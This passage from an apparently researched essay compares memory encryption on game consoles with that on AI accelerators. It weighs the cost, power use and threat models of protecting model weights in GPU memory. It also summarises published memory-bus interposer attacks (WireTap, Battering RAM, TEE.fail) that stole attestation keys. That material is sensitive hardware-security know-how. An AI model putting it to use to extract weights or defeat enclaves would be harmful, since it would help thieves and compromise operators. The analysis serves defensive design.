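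Harrison and colleagues cite Chen's decision to trust only the die as an example of a designer judging that tampering with a chip would cost more than the attacker could gain. In their view, good security architecture forces attackers to target chips instead of the circuit board, and memory encryption does this for attacks on the memory bus.

The model is crude because g varies from owner to owner. Someone who wants 30 games gains $1,800 and would find a $650 modification cheap. The model also treats the attackers as a single business, whereas hobbyists often do the research in their own time and publish it, so everyone else only has to compare g with c. The calculation is also different for AI model weights, since a thief may need to extract them from only one accelerator.

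### One secret, one bug or one disc drive

Every original Xbox had the same key, so c for everyone after Huang was only the price of a modchip and some soldering. The Xbox 360's memory keys differ on every console and change each time it starts. Someone who opened the processor and extracted one console's keys would have to do the same to the next console, so c would stay high.

A software bug can bring c close to zero, because every console runs the same software and an owner can copy the exploit for free. By the end of 2010, a million Wii owners had installed the Homebrew Channel, a program for launching unofficial software. That was about 1.4% of consoles sold, though not all of these owners copied games. Nintendo also had to keep responding with system updates. By the hackers' count, it released nine in three years, and only one added a feature that owners might want.

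Attackers take the easiest route, so making one route harder does little if another stays easy. On the Xbox 360, hackers modified the DVD drive's software so that the console accepted copied discs. In their 2010 talk, Bushing and colleagues praised the console's security system but called its drives "completely hacked". A commenter on Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), an article about why people attack consoles, dates the drive hack to 2006.

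This hack did not involve the console's memory. The copied games still had valid signatures, and the console encrypted their code as usual. For an owner who only wanted free games, memory encryption hardly raised c. It was more useful against people who wanted to change a game's code to cheat online or run their own software.

### What encryption costs

Huang gave no figure for the delay that encrypting the original Xbox's buses would cause. The 5.5% slowdown that Gueron measured on Intel's engine is only a rough guide, because it includes the overhead of a counter tree, which the Xbox 360 did not use.

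Huang argued that encrypting the link he tapped would raise the power needed to drive it more than tenfold. A wire uses most of its power when its voltage changes. The link was idle most of the time and carried zeros, so its activity was well below 10%. A good cipher would send random-looking data even when the console had nothing to send, pushing the activity towards 100%.

That estimate is too high for memory encryption like the Xbox 360's. The engine encrypts a cache line only when the processor sends one to memory, so encryption adds no traffic when the bus is idle. Random-looking ciphertext still makes the wires switch more often than ordinary data, which contains many zeros, and the cipher circuits also use power. But Huang's tenfold increase covered only the power for driving one link, a small part of what a console uses.

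Huang warned that one wrong bit could corrupt a large block of data, and that with a stream cipher the corruption would continue until the sender and receiver were resynchronized. His point about stream ciphers applies if the receiver loses its place in the stream. With RC4, a flipped bit corrupts only that bit of the decrypted data.

When AES decrypts a block containing an error, it spreads the error over all 16 bytes. In a texture that uses four bytes per pixel, a flipped bit would normally change the colour of one pixel, but with AES it would turn four pixels into noise. An integrity check makes the consequences worse. On the Xbox 360, an accidental error in checked memory would halt a hardware thread, just as deliberate tampering does.

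The cipher circuits and check values also take up space on the die. On the Xbox 360, the SRAM for the check values was a sixteenth the size of the second-level cache.

Security can also make a console harder to build and repair. The back of the original Xbox's circuit board had a test point for every pin of the flash chip, which helped Microsoft find faults in the factory. Huang pointed out that the same points would let someone reprogram the chip without soldering. A sprayed-on coating over them would have hindered both attackers and repair technicians. Encrypted memory causes a similar problem, because an engineer who probes the bus to find a fault sees only ciphertext.

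Physical protection was not obviously cheaper than encryption. Huang considered sealing the electronics in resin or wrapping them in a membrane that detects tampering, and called this expensive, impractical and bad for cooling. A cheaper option was for the console to periodically hash its most important code in memory and compare the result with a known value. This would have made the code harder to patch, but it would not have hidden keys from someone reading the bus.

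Huang's figures also give a rough idea of how much Microsoft could afford to spend. Suppose that a pirate would otherwise have bought 20 games, which would have earned Microsoft about $250. If encryption reduced the share of owners who pirate by one percentage point, it would be worth $2.50 per console:

```
Worth per console  =  drop in share of pirates  x  profit lost per pirate
                   =  0.01  x  $250
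                   =  $2.50
```

The true value is probably lower, because many people who copy a game would never have paid for it. But the sum leaves out losses from cheating, which drives honest players away from online services. Design costs matter less, since Microsoft can spread them over tens of millions of consoles. The main difficulty is estimating how much piracy the encryption prevented.

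### Why did the Xbox One last so long?

One measure of the benefit is how long a console resists attack. Tsang argues in *Requirements Framework for Video Game Console Security*, a set of university slides, that an exploit does less economic harm if hackers find it late, or if it needs extra hardware or a particular game. The Xbox One did very well by this measure. It went on sale in 2013, and Bliss, the first public attack on its boot ROM, came in 2026. Microsoft claimed on Chen's staff page, written before Bliss, that no other console had resisted attack for so long.

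The length of that record depends on what counts as a break. Collateral Damage, the 2024 software exploit, did not take over the whole console, but people used it to copy decrypted games. According to a Hacker News commenter, a group then got the Xbox One edition of *Minecraft* to run on a PC.

The Xbox One's owners also had less reason to attack it, which lowers g in the attacker's sum. Microsoft offered a developer mode that let anyone who registered run their own programs, including emulators that play games from older consoles. One commenter needed about 30 minutes to set it up. Others point out that most of the console's games were also available on PC, often in better versions, so people who wanted to copy them or cheat could do it there.

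Microsoft may have intended this. Another Hacker News commenter, writing from memory, says a Microsoft developer called the mode a deliberate deterrent in a talk. Tsang also suggests the mode as a compromise that a console maker could use to delay attacks.

Steil had made a similar argument about the PlayStation 3. He counted almost four years between its release and the first hack that let people run copied games, and he attributed the delay to Sony's decision to let owners install Linux. He wrote that hackers might never have broken the console if Sony had kept that option. The hackers who did break it gave the removal of Linux as their motive, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

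The people who find an exploit need not be the people who use it, though several commenters on Steil's article insisted that piracy had been the real motive. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*, a set of notes by the group that Bushing belonged to, describes a large community of amateur programmers on the Wii, whose work pirates benefited from. On the PlayStation 3, almost everyone who used the group's exploits was interested in piracy. If hobbyists usually do the research and pirates then use it, a developer mode can reduce piracy by leaving fewer volunteers to bear F.

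A commenter on Hacker News offers a different explanation for the PlayStation 3, which is that Linux protected the console by leading attackers to the wrong target. According to the commenter, hackers did try to break the console during those years, but they started from Linux and spent their effort on the hypervisor, which turned out to be very secure, when the part of the system that runs games was much easier to attack.

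Opinions on the Xbox One differ in the same way. One commenter insists that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 "badly wanted to attack this system" and could not. If so, the developer mode mattered less and Microsoft's engineering more. But memory encryption was only one part of that engineering, which also included a hypervisor, fuses against downgrades, a boot ROM with no known bugs, and keys that changed between software versions. The changing keys lower g, because a hack of one version does not unlock games that need a later one. The opening of the Bliss abstract, which Thinkst reproduces, does not mention memory encryption.

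### The PlayStation 4

Sony's PlayStation 4 came out in the same year as the Xbox One, and AMD helped design the main chips of both. In the abstract of his 2019 talk, Chen claimed that hackers had not managed to use either console for piracy or cheating in almost six years.

This description was generous to the PlayStation 4. *Console Hacking 2015* (fail0verflow, 2015) includes output from Linux running on the console. *Console Hacking 2016* (marcan42, 2016) describes the method, which was to copy the system's code, find a bug in the web browser, and then find one in the operating system. Running Linux isn't piracy, so Chen could still have been right in a narrow sense. But hackers had control of the operating system within about two years, much sooner than on the Xbox One.

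The slides by marcan42 suggest reasons for the difference other than Microsoft's memory encryption. The PlayStation 4 had no hypervisor, so an attacker who took over the operating system did not face another layer of protection. It had a security processor, but marcan42 describes it as one "that you can just ignore". The hackers also relied on software bugs, which memory encryption does not address.

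The hackers also needed a copy of the code to look for bugs, and they got it through PCI Express, a standard link between devices and a processor. A device on this link can request data from main memory, though hardware in the console limits which areas it can access. An encryption engine next to the memory controller would decrypt the data for any request this hardware allows, so encryption might not have prevented the copying.

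### Six consoles and too many differences

The times for the first four consoles below come from Steil, who measured how long it took until someone first ran their own software or copied games. He left out the Xbox 360's drive hack.

| Console | Main memory encrypted? | Could owners run their own software officially? | Time until hackers broke in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox (2001) | No | No | 4 months |
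| Xbox 360 (2005) | Code and some sensitive data | No | 12 months |
| Wii (2006) | No | No | 1 month |
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | No | Linux, until Sony removed it | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony began removing Linux |
| PlayStation 4 (2013) | Unknown | No | About 2 years |
| Xbox One (2013) | Yes, but the extent is unclear | Yes, in developer mode | More than 10 years to Collateral Damage, 12 to Bliss |

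The answer depends on which consoles are compared. Encryption looks extremely effective if the Xbox One is compared with the Wii, which it outlasted by more than a decade. But it looks useless if the PlayStation 3 is compared with the Xbox 360, because the PlayStation 3 lasted four times as long without encrypting its memory. If the PlayStation 3's time is counted from when Sony began to withdraw Linux, those two consoles lasted equally long. The two consoles that lasted longest both let owners run their own software, so the table fits Steil's theory at least as well as any theory about encryption.

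When Steil presented his table during Bushing and colleagues' talk, he warned that "Correlation is not causation". He thought that better security generally delayed hackers for longer, but Nintendo's GameCube had rather weak security and still lasted 12 months, as long as the Xbox 360. Steil attributed this to hackers being busy with the original Xbox, which was more powerful and more interesting to them.

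The dates are also unreliable because they record when hackers published an attack, which may be long after they found it. A commenter on Hacker News notes that console makers patch published exploits quickly, so hackers have a reason to keep exploits secret until the maker stops supporting the console.

A comparison of six consoles can't separate the effect of memory encryption from those of hypervisors, developer modes, games on PC and the number of attackers. More consoles would help only if these features varied independently, and they usually don't, because a company that encrypts memory tends to add other defences too. A fair test would need two versions of the same console, sold in the same years, that differ only in whether they encrypt memory.

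The methods of attack are better evidence than the survival times. Hackers got useful results by tapping or disturbing a bus on the original Xbox, the Wii and the PlayStation 3. None of the published takeovers of the Xbox 360 or Xbox One depended on tapping or disturbing the memory bus, which suggests that encryption closed off an easy method of attack.

Microsoft and Nintendo could have blocked some of the earlier attacks more cheaply, with a signature check on the original Xbox and a memory wipe on the Wii. But designers can add specific fixes like these only for attacks they foresee, whereas encryption also hides data from bus taps that nobody predicted. At a few dollars per console or less, encryption was probably worth it for Microsoft, even though attackers could still get in more easily through disc drives and software bugs.

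## Could AI accelerators encrypt their memory at full bandwidth?

The Xbox Series X can move 560 gigabytes per second between its processor and its memory. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU (graphics processing unit) for AI, can move 22 terabytes per second, about 39 times as much. An encryption engine that needs few transistors in a console could need many more at that speed. But AI chips also have far more transistors than console chips, and NVIDIA already sells one accelerator that encrypts the memory attached to it.

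### Which accelerators encrypt their memory?

An accelerator also exchanges data with the server's main processor over PCI Express and with other accelerators over faster links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Manufacturers write much more about encrypting these links than about encrypting memory, and the two are easy to confuse.

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, have a confidential-computing mode designed to keep a customer's data from the company that runs the server. In this mode, an H100 encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor and blocks outside access to a protected part of its HBM, but the data in that memory is still plaintext. NVIDIA considers HBM safe from common physical attack tools such as interposers because the memory is inside the GPU's package.

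Data also travels unencrypted between Hopper GPUs, as NVIDIA (2025) states in the release notes for its confidential-computing software. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, dedicated circuits do this at close to the link's full speed.

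The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is the clearest case of an accelerator that encrypts its memory. It is a data-centre card for AI and graphics with 96 GB of GDDR7, according to NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge*. NVIDIA states in its release notes that the card encrypts traffic between the GPU and this memory, which is outside the package. The entries for Hopper and for the B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM, are almost identical but lack this statement. NVIDIA therefore seems to trust everything inside the package and to encrypt memory only when it is outside.

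It isn't completely certain whether the B200 encrypts its HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean the HBM is encrypted. But their description also covers Hopper, whose HBM is plaintext, so the phrase is weak evidence. They name PCI Express and DDR memory as examples of buses to protect against interposers, and they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks".

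For Rubin, NVIDIA promises a "fully encrypted, coherent trusted execution environment" across a rack of 72 GPUs and their main processors. The encrypted paths it lists are PCI Express, NVLink, and NVLink-C2C, which connects the main processors to the GPUs and to each other. The list does not include the HBM4 attached to each GPU. So *CloakLM*'s description of model weights as plaintext behind access controls is right for Hopper and probably for NVIDIA's later HBM accelerators.

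| NVIDIA GPU | Memory | Is the memory encrypted? | Is NVLink encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | HBM, inside the package | No | No |
| B200 (Blackwell) | HBM, inside the package | Probably not | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (Blackwell) | GDDR7, on the board | Yes | – |
| Rubin | HBM4, inside the package | Not among the listed paths | Yes |

AMD is less specific about its Instinct accelerators. For the MI350P, it lists secure boot, checks on the hardware's identity and encrypted "GPU communication", which probably refers to links. AMD's page on confidential AI describes extending protection from the main processor to accelerators through a shared protocol for trusted devices. AMD (2026) announced the MI400 series with HBM4 and "advanced security". None of these descriptions shows that an Instinct GPU encrypts its HBM.

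It is unclear whether Google's TPUs or Microsoft's Maia accelerators encrypt their memory. Microsoft has relevant experience, since Andrews and Grossman presented the Series X as members of its Azure Silicon Architecture Team, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud business. But their slides cover only the console, and a company that can build an encryption engine may still leave it out of a chip whose memory is inside the package.

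### Counting the circuits

At a clock speed of 1.5 GHz, which is a reasonable assumption for a large chip, a pipelined AES circuit that starts a new 16-byte block every cycle handles

```
16 bytes  x  1.5 billion blocks per second  =  24 GB/s
```

An engine for the Series X would need 24 such circuits, slightly more than the 20 that would be enough at the console's own faster clock. NVIDIA gives a peak of 8 TB/s for Blackwell's HBM and 22 TB/s for Rubin's, along with the number of transistors in each GPU:

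| Chip | Memory bandwidth | AES circuits | Transistors | Circuits per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox Series X | 560 GB/s | 24 | 15.3 billion | 1.6 |
| Blackwell | 8 TB/s | 334 | 208 billion | 1.6 |
| Rubin | 22 TB/s | 917 | 336 billion | 2.7 |

AMD's MI400 series would need about 817 circuits to encrypt its memory at 19.6 TB/s, the bandwidth AMD promised before launch, according to CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs*.

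The last column of the table matters most. Blackwell has about 14 times the bandwidth of the Series X, but also about 14 times as many transistors, so encryption would take up about the same share of the chip. On Rubin, the share would be less than twice as large. This comparison holds for any size of AES circuit, as long as the circuit needs the same number of transistors on each chip. If Microsoft could fit full-bandwidth encryption into a console chip, transistor count is unlikely to prevent NVIDIA from adding it to an accelerator.

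A rough estimate of the circuit's size supports this. AES with a 128-bit key processes each block in ten rounds, and each round replaces all 16 bytes using small circuits called S-boxes. A full pipeline therefore has 160 S-boxes. Allowing 1,000 logic gates for each S-box and its share of the surrounding circuitry, and four transistors per gate, gives 640,000 transistors. Rounding up to a million leaves some room for the circuits that prepare the keys:

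```
917 circuits  x  1 million transistors  =  about 0.9 billion
0.9 billion / 336 billion               =  about 0.3% of Rubin
```

Some designs would need more transistors. NVIDIA uses 256-bit keys on its links, which require 14 rounds of AES instead of ten. A scheme that applies AES directly to the data, as AMD's server processors do, also needs separate circuits for encryption and decryption. With both changes, encryption's share of the chip's transistors would rise to about 0.8%. The transistor count leaves out wiring and is only a rough guide to area, because designers can pack some kinds of circuit more tightly than others. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before encryption took up a large part of the chip.

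NVIDIA already encrypts data on Rubin's links. For each GPU, it lists bandwidths of 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, 1.8 TB/s for NVLink-C2C and 256 GB/s for PCI Express, counting both directions. The total is about 5.7 TB/s, roughly ten times the Series X's memory bandwidth and a quarter of Rubin's own. If Rubin can encrypt all three links at full speed, encrypting its memory at full bandwidth would take about four times as much encryption hardware as the chip already has.

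NVIDIA has also built encryption for fast memory into the RTX PRO 6000, though the release notes don't specify the cipher or how much it slows the memory. NVIDIA describes the workstation edition as having a 512-bit memory interface with sixteen controllers. Under the GDDR7 standard, an interface this wide can carry at most about 3.1 TB/s, and encrypting at that rate would take 128 AES circuits, or eight per controller. Even at the Series X's speed per pin, the interface would carry 896 GB/s. The server edition probably has the same interface, and if so, it encrypts memory with more bandwidth than any Xbox's, unless encryption slows it considerably.

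### Power

The circuits also need power, and this may be a bigger obstacle than their size. At 8 TB/s, Blackwell moves 64 trillion bits per second to and from memory. Every picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) that the cipher spends on a bit would therefore add 64 watts:

| Energy per encrypted bit | Blackwell, 8 TB/s | Rubin, 22 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 picojoules | 6.4 W | 17.6 W |
| 0.5 picojoules | 32 W | 88 W |
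| 1 picojoule | 64 W | 176 W |

NVIDIA tested the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, with a power limit of 1,100 watts. An efficient engine at the top of the table would use less than 1% of that, and one at the bottom would use about 6%. In a data centre short of electricity, this would leave less power for computation. An engine's energy use depends on the manufacturing process and circuit design, and NVIDIA doesn't give a figure for the engine in the RTX PRO 6000.

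These figures assume the GPU always uses its full memory bandwidth. The AES circuits use much less power when little data is moving.

### Why a GPU can wait

If each of the ten AES rounds takes one clock cycle, encryption adds at least 6.7 nanoseconds to a memory access. This delay can slow an ordinary processor core, which runs only one or two sequences of instructions at a time. If the next instruction needs data from memory, the core may sit idle until the data arrives.

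A GPU keeps many more threads (separate sequences of instructions) ready to run. When one group of threads has to wait for memory, the GPU switches to another. As long as enough requests are in progress, a longer delay doesn't reduce the amount of data that arrives each second. Keeping Rubin's memory fully busy during the extra delay would take

```
22 TB/s  x  6.7 nanoseconds   =  147 KB more data in progress
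147 KB / 224 processor blocks =  about 650 bytes per block
```

Each of these blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, would need about five more 128-byte lines in transit from memory at any moment. That is a small burden for hardware built to track many requests at once. AI software also tends to read weights in a predictable order, so it can request them before it needs them.

Gueron's scheme for SGX can hide most of the delay even on an ordinary processor, because the engine can compute the AES output while the data is still on its way. This works only if the engine already has the line's version counter. If the counter is in memory, fetching it uses bandwidth, and it may arrive no earlier than the data.

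A GPU cannot compensate for lost bandwidth by switching threads, because all its threads share the same memory. Reading weights from memory often limits how fast a language model generates text. Encryption alone adds no data to the memory bus. Integrity protection is harder to provide at full bandwidth because the check values and counters it stores in memory must also cross the bus.

### Why a link is easier to protect than memory

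NVIDIA's method of protecting its links would not work for memory. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the GPU and the main processor each keep a counter of the messages they have exchanged, whose value affects how they encrypt each message. The receiver decrypts with its own counter and ignores any value that arrives with the message. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the receiver's counter has already advanced, so the message fails its integrity check.

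One counter is enough for messages because they arrive in order. But a GPU can read memory in any order, and it may read a line a microsecond or a month after writing it. To detect a replay, it would have to keep track of the current version of every line, and Rubin's 288 GB of HBM4 contains more than two billion 128-byte lines. The memory chips can't detect replays themselves because they only store data and have no keys or counters.

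Using one key for a long time also causes problems. In its release notes, NVIDIA advises customers to consider how AES keys wear out under extreme use. As the number of blocks encrypted under one key approaches 2^64, AES output in counter-based schemes becomes distinguishable from random data. A GPU that wrote to memory continuously at 22 TB/s would reach that number in about five months, and a cautious designer would replace the key much sooner. Replacing it would mean reading all 288 GB of memory, re-encrypting it and writing it back, which is 576 GB of traffic. At full bandwidth this would take about 26 milliseconds, so an operator could reasonably do it every day.

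### Three gigabytes of check values

At the Xbox 360's two bytes per 128-byte line, an accelerator with 192 GB of memory would need 3 GB of check values to protect all of it, and Rubin would need 4.5 GB. On-die SRAM normally uses six transistors per bit, so

```
4.5 GB of SRAM  =  38.7 billion bits  x  6 transistors  =  232 billion transistors
```

That is more than two-thirds of the transistors in the whole GPU. Even the RTX PRO 6000, with only 96 GB, would need 1.5 GB of check values, about 12 times the 128 MB of on-die cache that NVIDIA lists for the workstation version.

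The check values would have to go in the attached memory, where they would take up both space and bandwidth. The cost depends on how long each check value is and how much data it covers. The table assumes that the GPU reads data in long, continuous runs:

| What Rubin would store | Space for 288 GB of data | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2-byte check value for every 128 bytes | 4.5 GB | 1.6% |
| 8-byte check value for every 128 bytes | 18 GB | 6.3% |
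| 8-byte check value and 8-byte counter for every 128 bytes | 36 GB | 12.5% |
| 16-byte check value for every 4 KB | 1.1 GB | 0.4% |

The two-byte version has low overhead, but it is no stronger than the Xbox 360's check. The version in the last row is strong and also has low overhead, because each value covers much more data. However, the GPU must read all 4 KB to check any part of it, so a program that needs a single 128-byte line would cause 32 times as much traffic as it would without the check.

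Scattered reads add a lot of memory traffic with smaller blocks too. The GPU fetches check values in groups, and a continuous read uses the whole group. If a program jumps around in memory, every line of data may require a separate line of check values, which doubles the traffic.

Check values stored in memory also need protection against replay. The Xbox 360 avoided this need by keeping them on the die. With the same overhead as Gueron's counter tree, tags and counters would fill about 61 GB of Rubin's 288 GB. In the worst case, a single write could require five cache lines of traffic, and a program that only wrote to memory would then run at about a fifth of its normal speed. Newer trees can be more compact, but overhead on this scale is a reason a manufacturer might encrypt all of an accelerator's memory and check only a small part of it.

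### Weights that never change

Model weights avoid much of this overhead. A company serving a finished model loads the weights into the accelerator once, and the accelerator then reads them repeatedly without changing them. While the model is in use, there is no older version of the weights under the same key for an attacker to restore.

The GPU therefore doesn't need a counter for every line. It could keep one version number on the die for the entire model and include that number, along with each block's address, when it encrypts the block and computes its check value:

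1. When software loads a model, the GPU raises the version number, encrypts the weights and stores them with their check values.
2. It then marks that part of memory as read-only.
3. Each time it reads a block, it recomputes the check value using the version number on the die.
4. Before loading another model into the same memory, it raises the number again.

If an attacker restores a block from the previous model, the check fails because the old check value includes the old version number. The check also fails if the attacker moves a genuine block to a different address. For 200 GB of weights, a single version number on the die would replace 12.5 GB of eight-byte counters and the tree needed to protect them. The GPU would still have to store check values in memory, but it reads weights in long runs, so it could use the low-overhead 4 KB blocks from the table.

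The Xbox 360's whitening values were a similar shortcut for game code, which also stays the same after loading.

An accelerator's memory also holds data that changes. When a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results for the earlier text in the key-value cache. The GPU writes each entry once and reads it again for every later word, so one version number could cover a block of entries until the GPU reuses the space. Training changes the weights too, but the software usually updates all of them in each step, so the step count could serve as their version number.

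These savings require the GPU to have information about how a program uses its memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the goal of letting customers run their existing programs unchanged in confidential mode, which makes this difficult. An existing program doesn't mark which areas hold weights, and it may write to any address at any time. NVIDIA would have to add this information to its own software libraries, build hardware that detects read-only areas, or fall back on per-line counters for everything else. A company that designs a chip only for its own models could choose a simpler scheme.

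Encryption without these checks would still keep the weights secret, but tampering could be harder to notice than on a console. Corrupted program code usually crashes, but altering one encrypted block of weights would scramble 16 weights if each takes one byte, and the model might keep running with slightly worse answers. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the same reason for adding integrity checks to encrypted links, where a change could cause unnoticed errors.

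### What the measured slowdowns cover

NVIDIA's published performance tests don't measure the cost of encrypting memory. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company compares a server of B300 GPUs with confidential computing switched on and off. The servers ran Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, for between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests:

| Length of prompt and answer, in tokens | Loss of throughput | Average loss |
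|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 2.0% to 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 and 1,024 | 1.0% to 3.6% | 2.8% |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which is close to the best of these results, not the average.

NVIDIA attributes the loss to the extra time needed to send each piece of work to the GPU securely and to the lower speed of encrypted transfers from the main processor. Neither involves the GPU's own memory, and the B300 probably leaves its HBM in plaintext, as the B200 seems to. The results show that customers can get link encryption and isolation while losing a few percent of performance, but they don't measure any further loss from memory encryption.

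Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5% with memory encryption and integrity checks, but he measured it on a CPU, which is more sensitive to delay than a GPU and has far less memory bandwidth. The slowdown on an accelerator could therefore be higher or lower, depending on whether a program reads memory sequentially or from scattered addresses.

NVIDIA's software may make a better test possible. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026), its management library can report whether DRAM encryption is on, and *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_set_dram_encryption_mode* documents a function that changes the setting. Neither page names the GPUs that support it, but the RTX PRO 6000 is the obvious candidate. If that card does, anyone who has one could run the same model with memory encryption on and then off, changing nothing else. That would measure how much encryption slows the model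 at GDDR7 speeds, though a GPU with HBM4 has several times the bandwidth, and a full integrity check would slow it further.

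## Should AI accelerators encrypt their memory?

Encrypting an accelerator's memory looks affordable, so whether it is worth buying depends on who wants the contents of the memory and how close they can get to the machine. On both points an accelerator usually differs from a console:

| | Game console | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the machine | The likely attacker, at home | Usually a company with guards and locked doors |
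| What the attacker wants | Copied games, cheats, their own software | A model's weights, or use of the chip against its rules |
| Successes needed | One cheap method that works on many consoles | One theft per model |
| Where the memory is | On the circuit board | Usually HBM, inside the package |
| Attacker's resources | A hobbyist's time and tools | Anything up to those of a state |

### What one success is worth

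For an attack on N consoles to pay, N × g had to exceed F + N × c, with F for the research and c and g for the cost and gain per console. Someone who steals a model's weights needs to succeed only once. With N equal to one, the condition becomes

```
g  >  F + c
```

Making c larger than g deters console attackers only because they need many consoles. A weight thief pays both c and F only once, so it doesn't matter which of the two a defence raises. Suppose the weights are worth $100 million to a rival, the research costs $10 million, and the thief ruins $1 million worth of accelerators. The thief still makes $89 million.

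A speaker quoted by Semiconductor Engineering imagines a competitor stealing Tesla's weights instead of spending $3.5 million on a cluster of 70,000 GPUs. That figure is far too low, since it works out to $50 per GPU, but a realistic price would make theft more tempting.

This calculation leaves out the chance of failure, which guards increase. If only one attempt in 50 gets a working tap into the building and the weights out of it, the expected gain is 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million, which is less than the attack's $11 million cost. Console makers can't rely on guards because their machines are in customers' homes.

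A successful theft also requires the whole model, which may be spread across several chips. A trillion one-byte weights take up 1,000 GB, which requires the HBM of four Rubin GPUs, and the thief has to read all four. But a company that serves a popular model runs many copies of it, so a thief with continued access can ruin one set of GPUs and try again on the next.

### The case for leaving HBM in plaintext

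*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, sets out a threat model that lists links such as PCI Express as untrusted but excludes attacks that open the package to probe the HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur make a similar distinction in NVIDIA's own account.

There are good reasons to put the security boundary at the package. To tap HBM, a thief has to reach connections underneath the dies and keep the GPU running while doing so, since the weights fade soon after the power goes off. A large GPU can draw more than a kilowatt, so the thief also has to keep it cool with the package open. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, whereas Huang had to tap only ten signals on the original Xbox. None of the three attacks on server memory described below involved HBM.

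Someone with physical access to a server would have easier targets than the GPU's memory. The model's weights pass through storage, the network and often the main processor's memory before they reach the GPU. An employee with the right password can copy them without touching any hardware, and memory encryption doesn't prevent that.

*CloakLM* also calls the overhead of encrypting the weights "prohibitive", since a GPU reads them for every step of its work. This argument is the least convincing part of the case, because a GPU can hide a few nanoseconds of extra delay, and NVIDIA already encrypts the GDDR7 on its RTX PRO 6000 server card.

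A modest cost can still be a bad purchase, though. With 100,000 Blackwell GPUs running at full memory bandwidth and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the lowest and highest power estimates from the previous section come to

```
100,000 x 6.4 W  =  0.64 MW   =  about $0.6 million a year
100,000 x 64 W   =  6.4 MW    =  about $5.6 million a year
```

before cooling. A company could spend that money on guards, on better software security, or on checking the GPU's boot ROM. The Xbox One is a warning here, because Microsoft encrypted its memory and Semiconductor Engineering describes how the console fell to glitches in the boot ROM.

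Enclosures are another option. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes tamper-evident enclosures, which show afterwards that someone opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which erase secrets or destroy the chip when someone tries to open them. Both are hard to fit to AI hardware because coolant and high-speed data links have to pass through the enclosure. Huang raised the same objection about cooling when he considered sealing the Xbox.

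NVIDIA may have already changed its mind about encrypting HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100, an early Blackwell GPU, introduces HBM encryption. But it also says that no cloud company yet offered the B100 in confidential mode, so the claim did not come from a test. *CloakLM*, which is newer, describes Blackwell's HBM as plaintext. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect GPU memory, but access controls alone could do that.

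### "Too hard to tap"

Microsoft's developers thought in 2001 that nobody could tap a link as fast as HyperTransport, but Huang read the secret off it the next year. A similar argument appeared recently on NVIDIA's developer forum. In the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether someone with physical access could read the unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs. Someone replied that they could, but might struggle to obtain a protocol analyser because NVLink is proprietary. Huang had got round the same problem by building his own tap. NVIDIA's next GPU generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink.

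Server memory had a similar reputation. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the memory bus of a processor running SGX enclaves. Theirs is the set-up that Chuang and colleagues cite at about $170,000. Companies that relied on protected processors could therefore argue that such attacks belonged in well-funded laboratories. Three attacks published in October 2025 removed that argument:

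| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Device | Passive, under $1,000 | Active, about $50 | Passive, under $1,000 |
| Main result | Theft of an attestation key | Reading and changing protected memory | Theft of attestation and signing keys |
| Vendors' response | Intel: out of scope | Intel: out of scope, but newer chips have a mode that helps | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

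TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while SGX protects single programs. All three depend on attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about what it is and what code it is running, so that a remote customer can decide whether to send it secrets. Anyone who has the signing key can forge that statement for any machine.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they built their interposer from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* explains that they slowed the memory traffic to record it and recovered the attestation key within 45 minutes. Intel describes the central step as building a dictionary that matches ciphertext to plaintext for data that takes only a few different values.

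Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, grew out of an earlier attack called BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment against AMD's protected memory, according to SecurityWeek. Both attacks make two addresses point to the same location in memory. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. In Battering RAM, the interposer first passes every request on correctly, so the machine seems normal. At the flip of a switch, it then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. KU Leuven says the attack requires only limited access to a server's motherboard.

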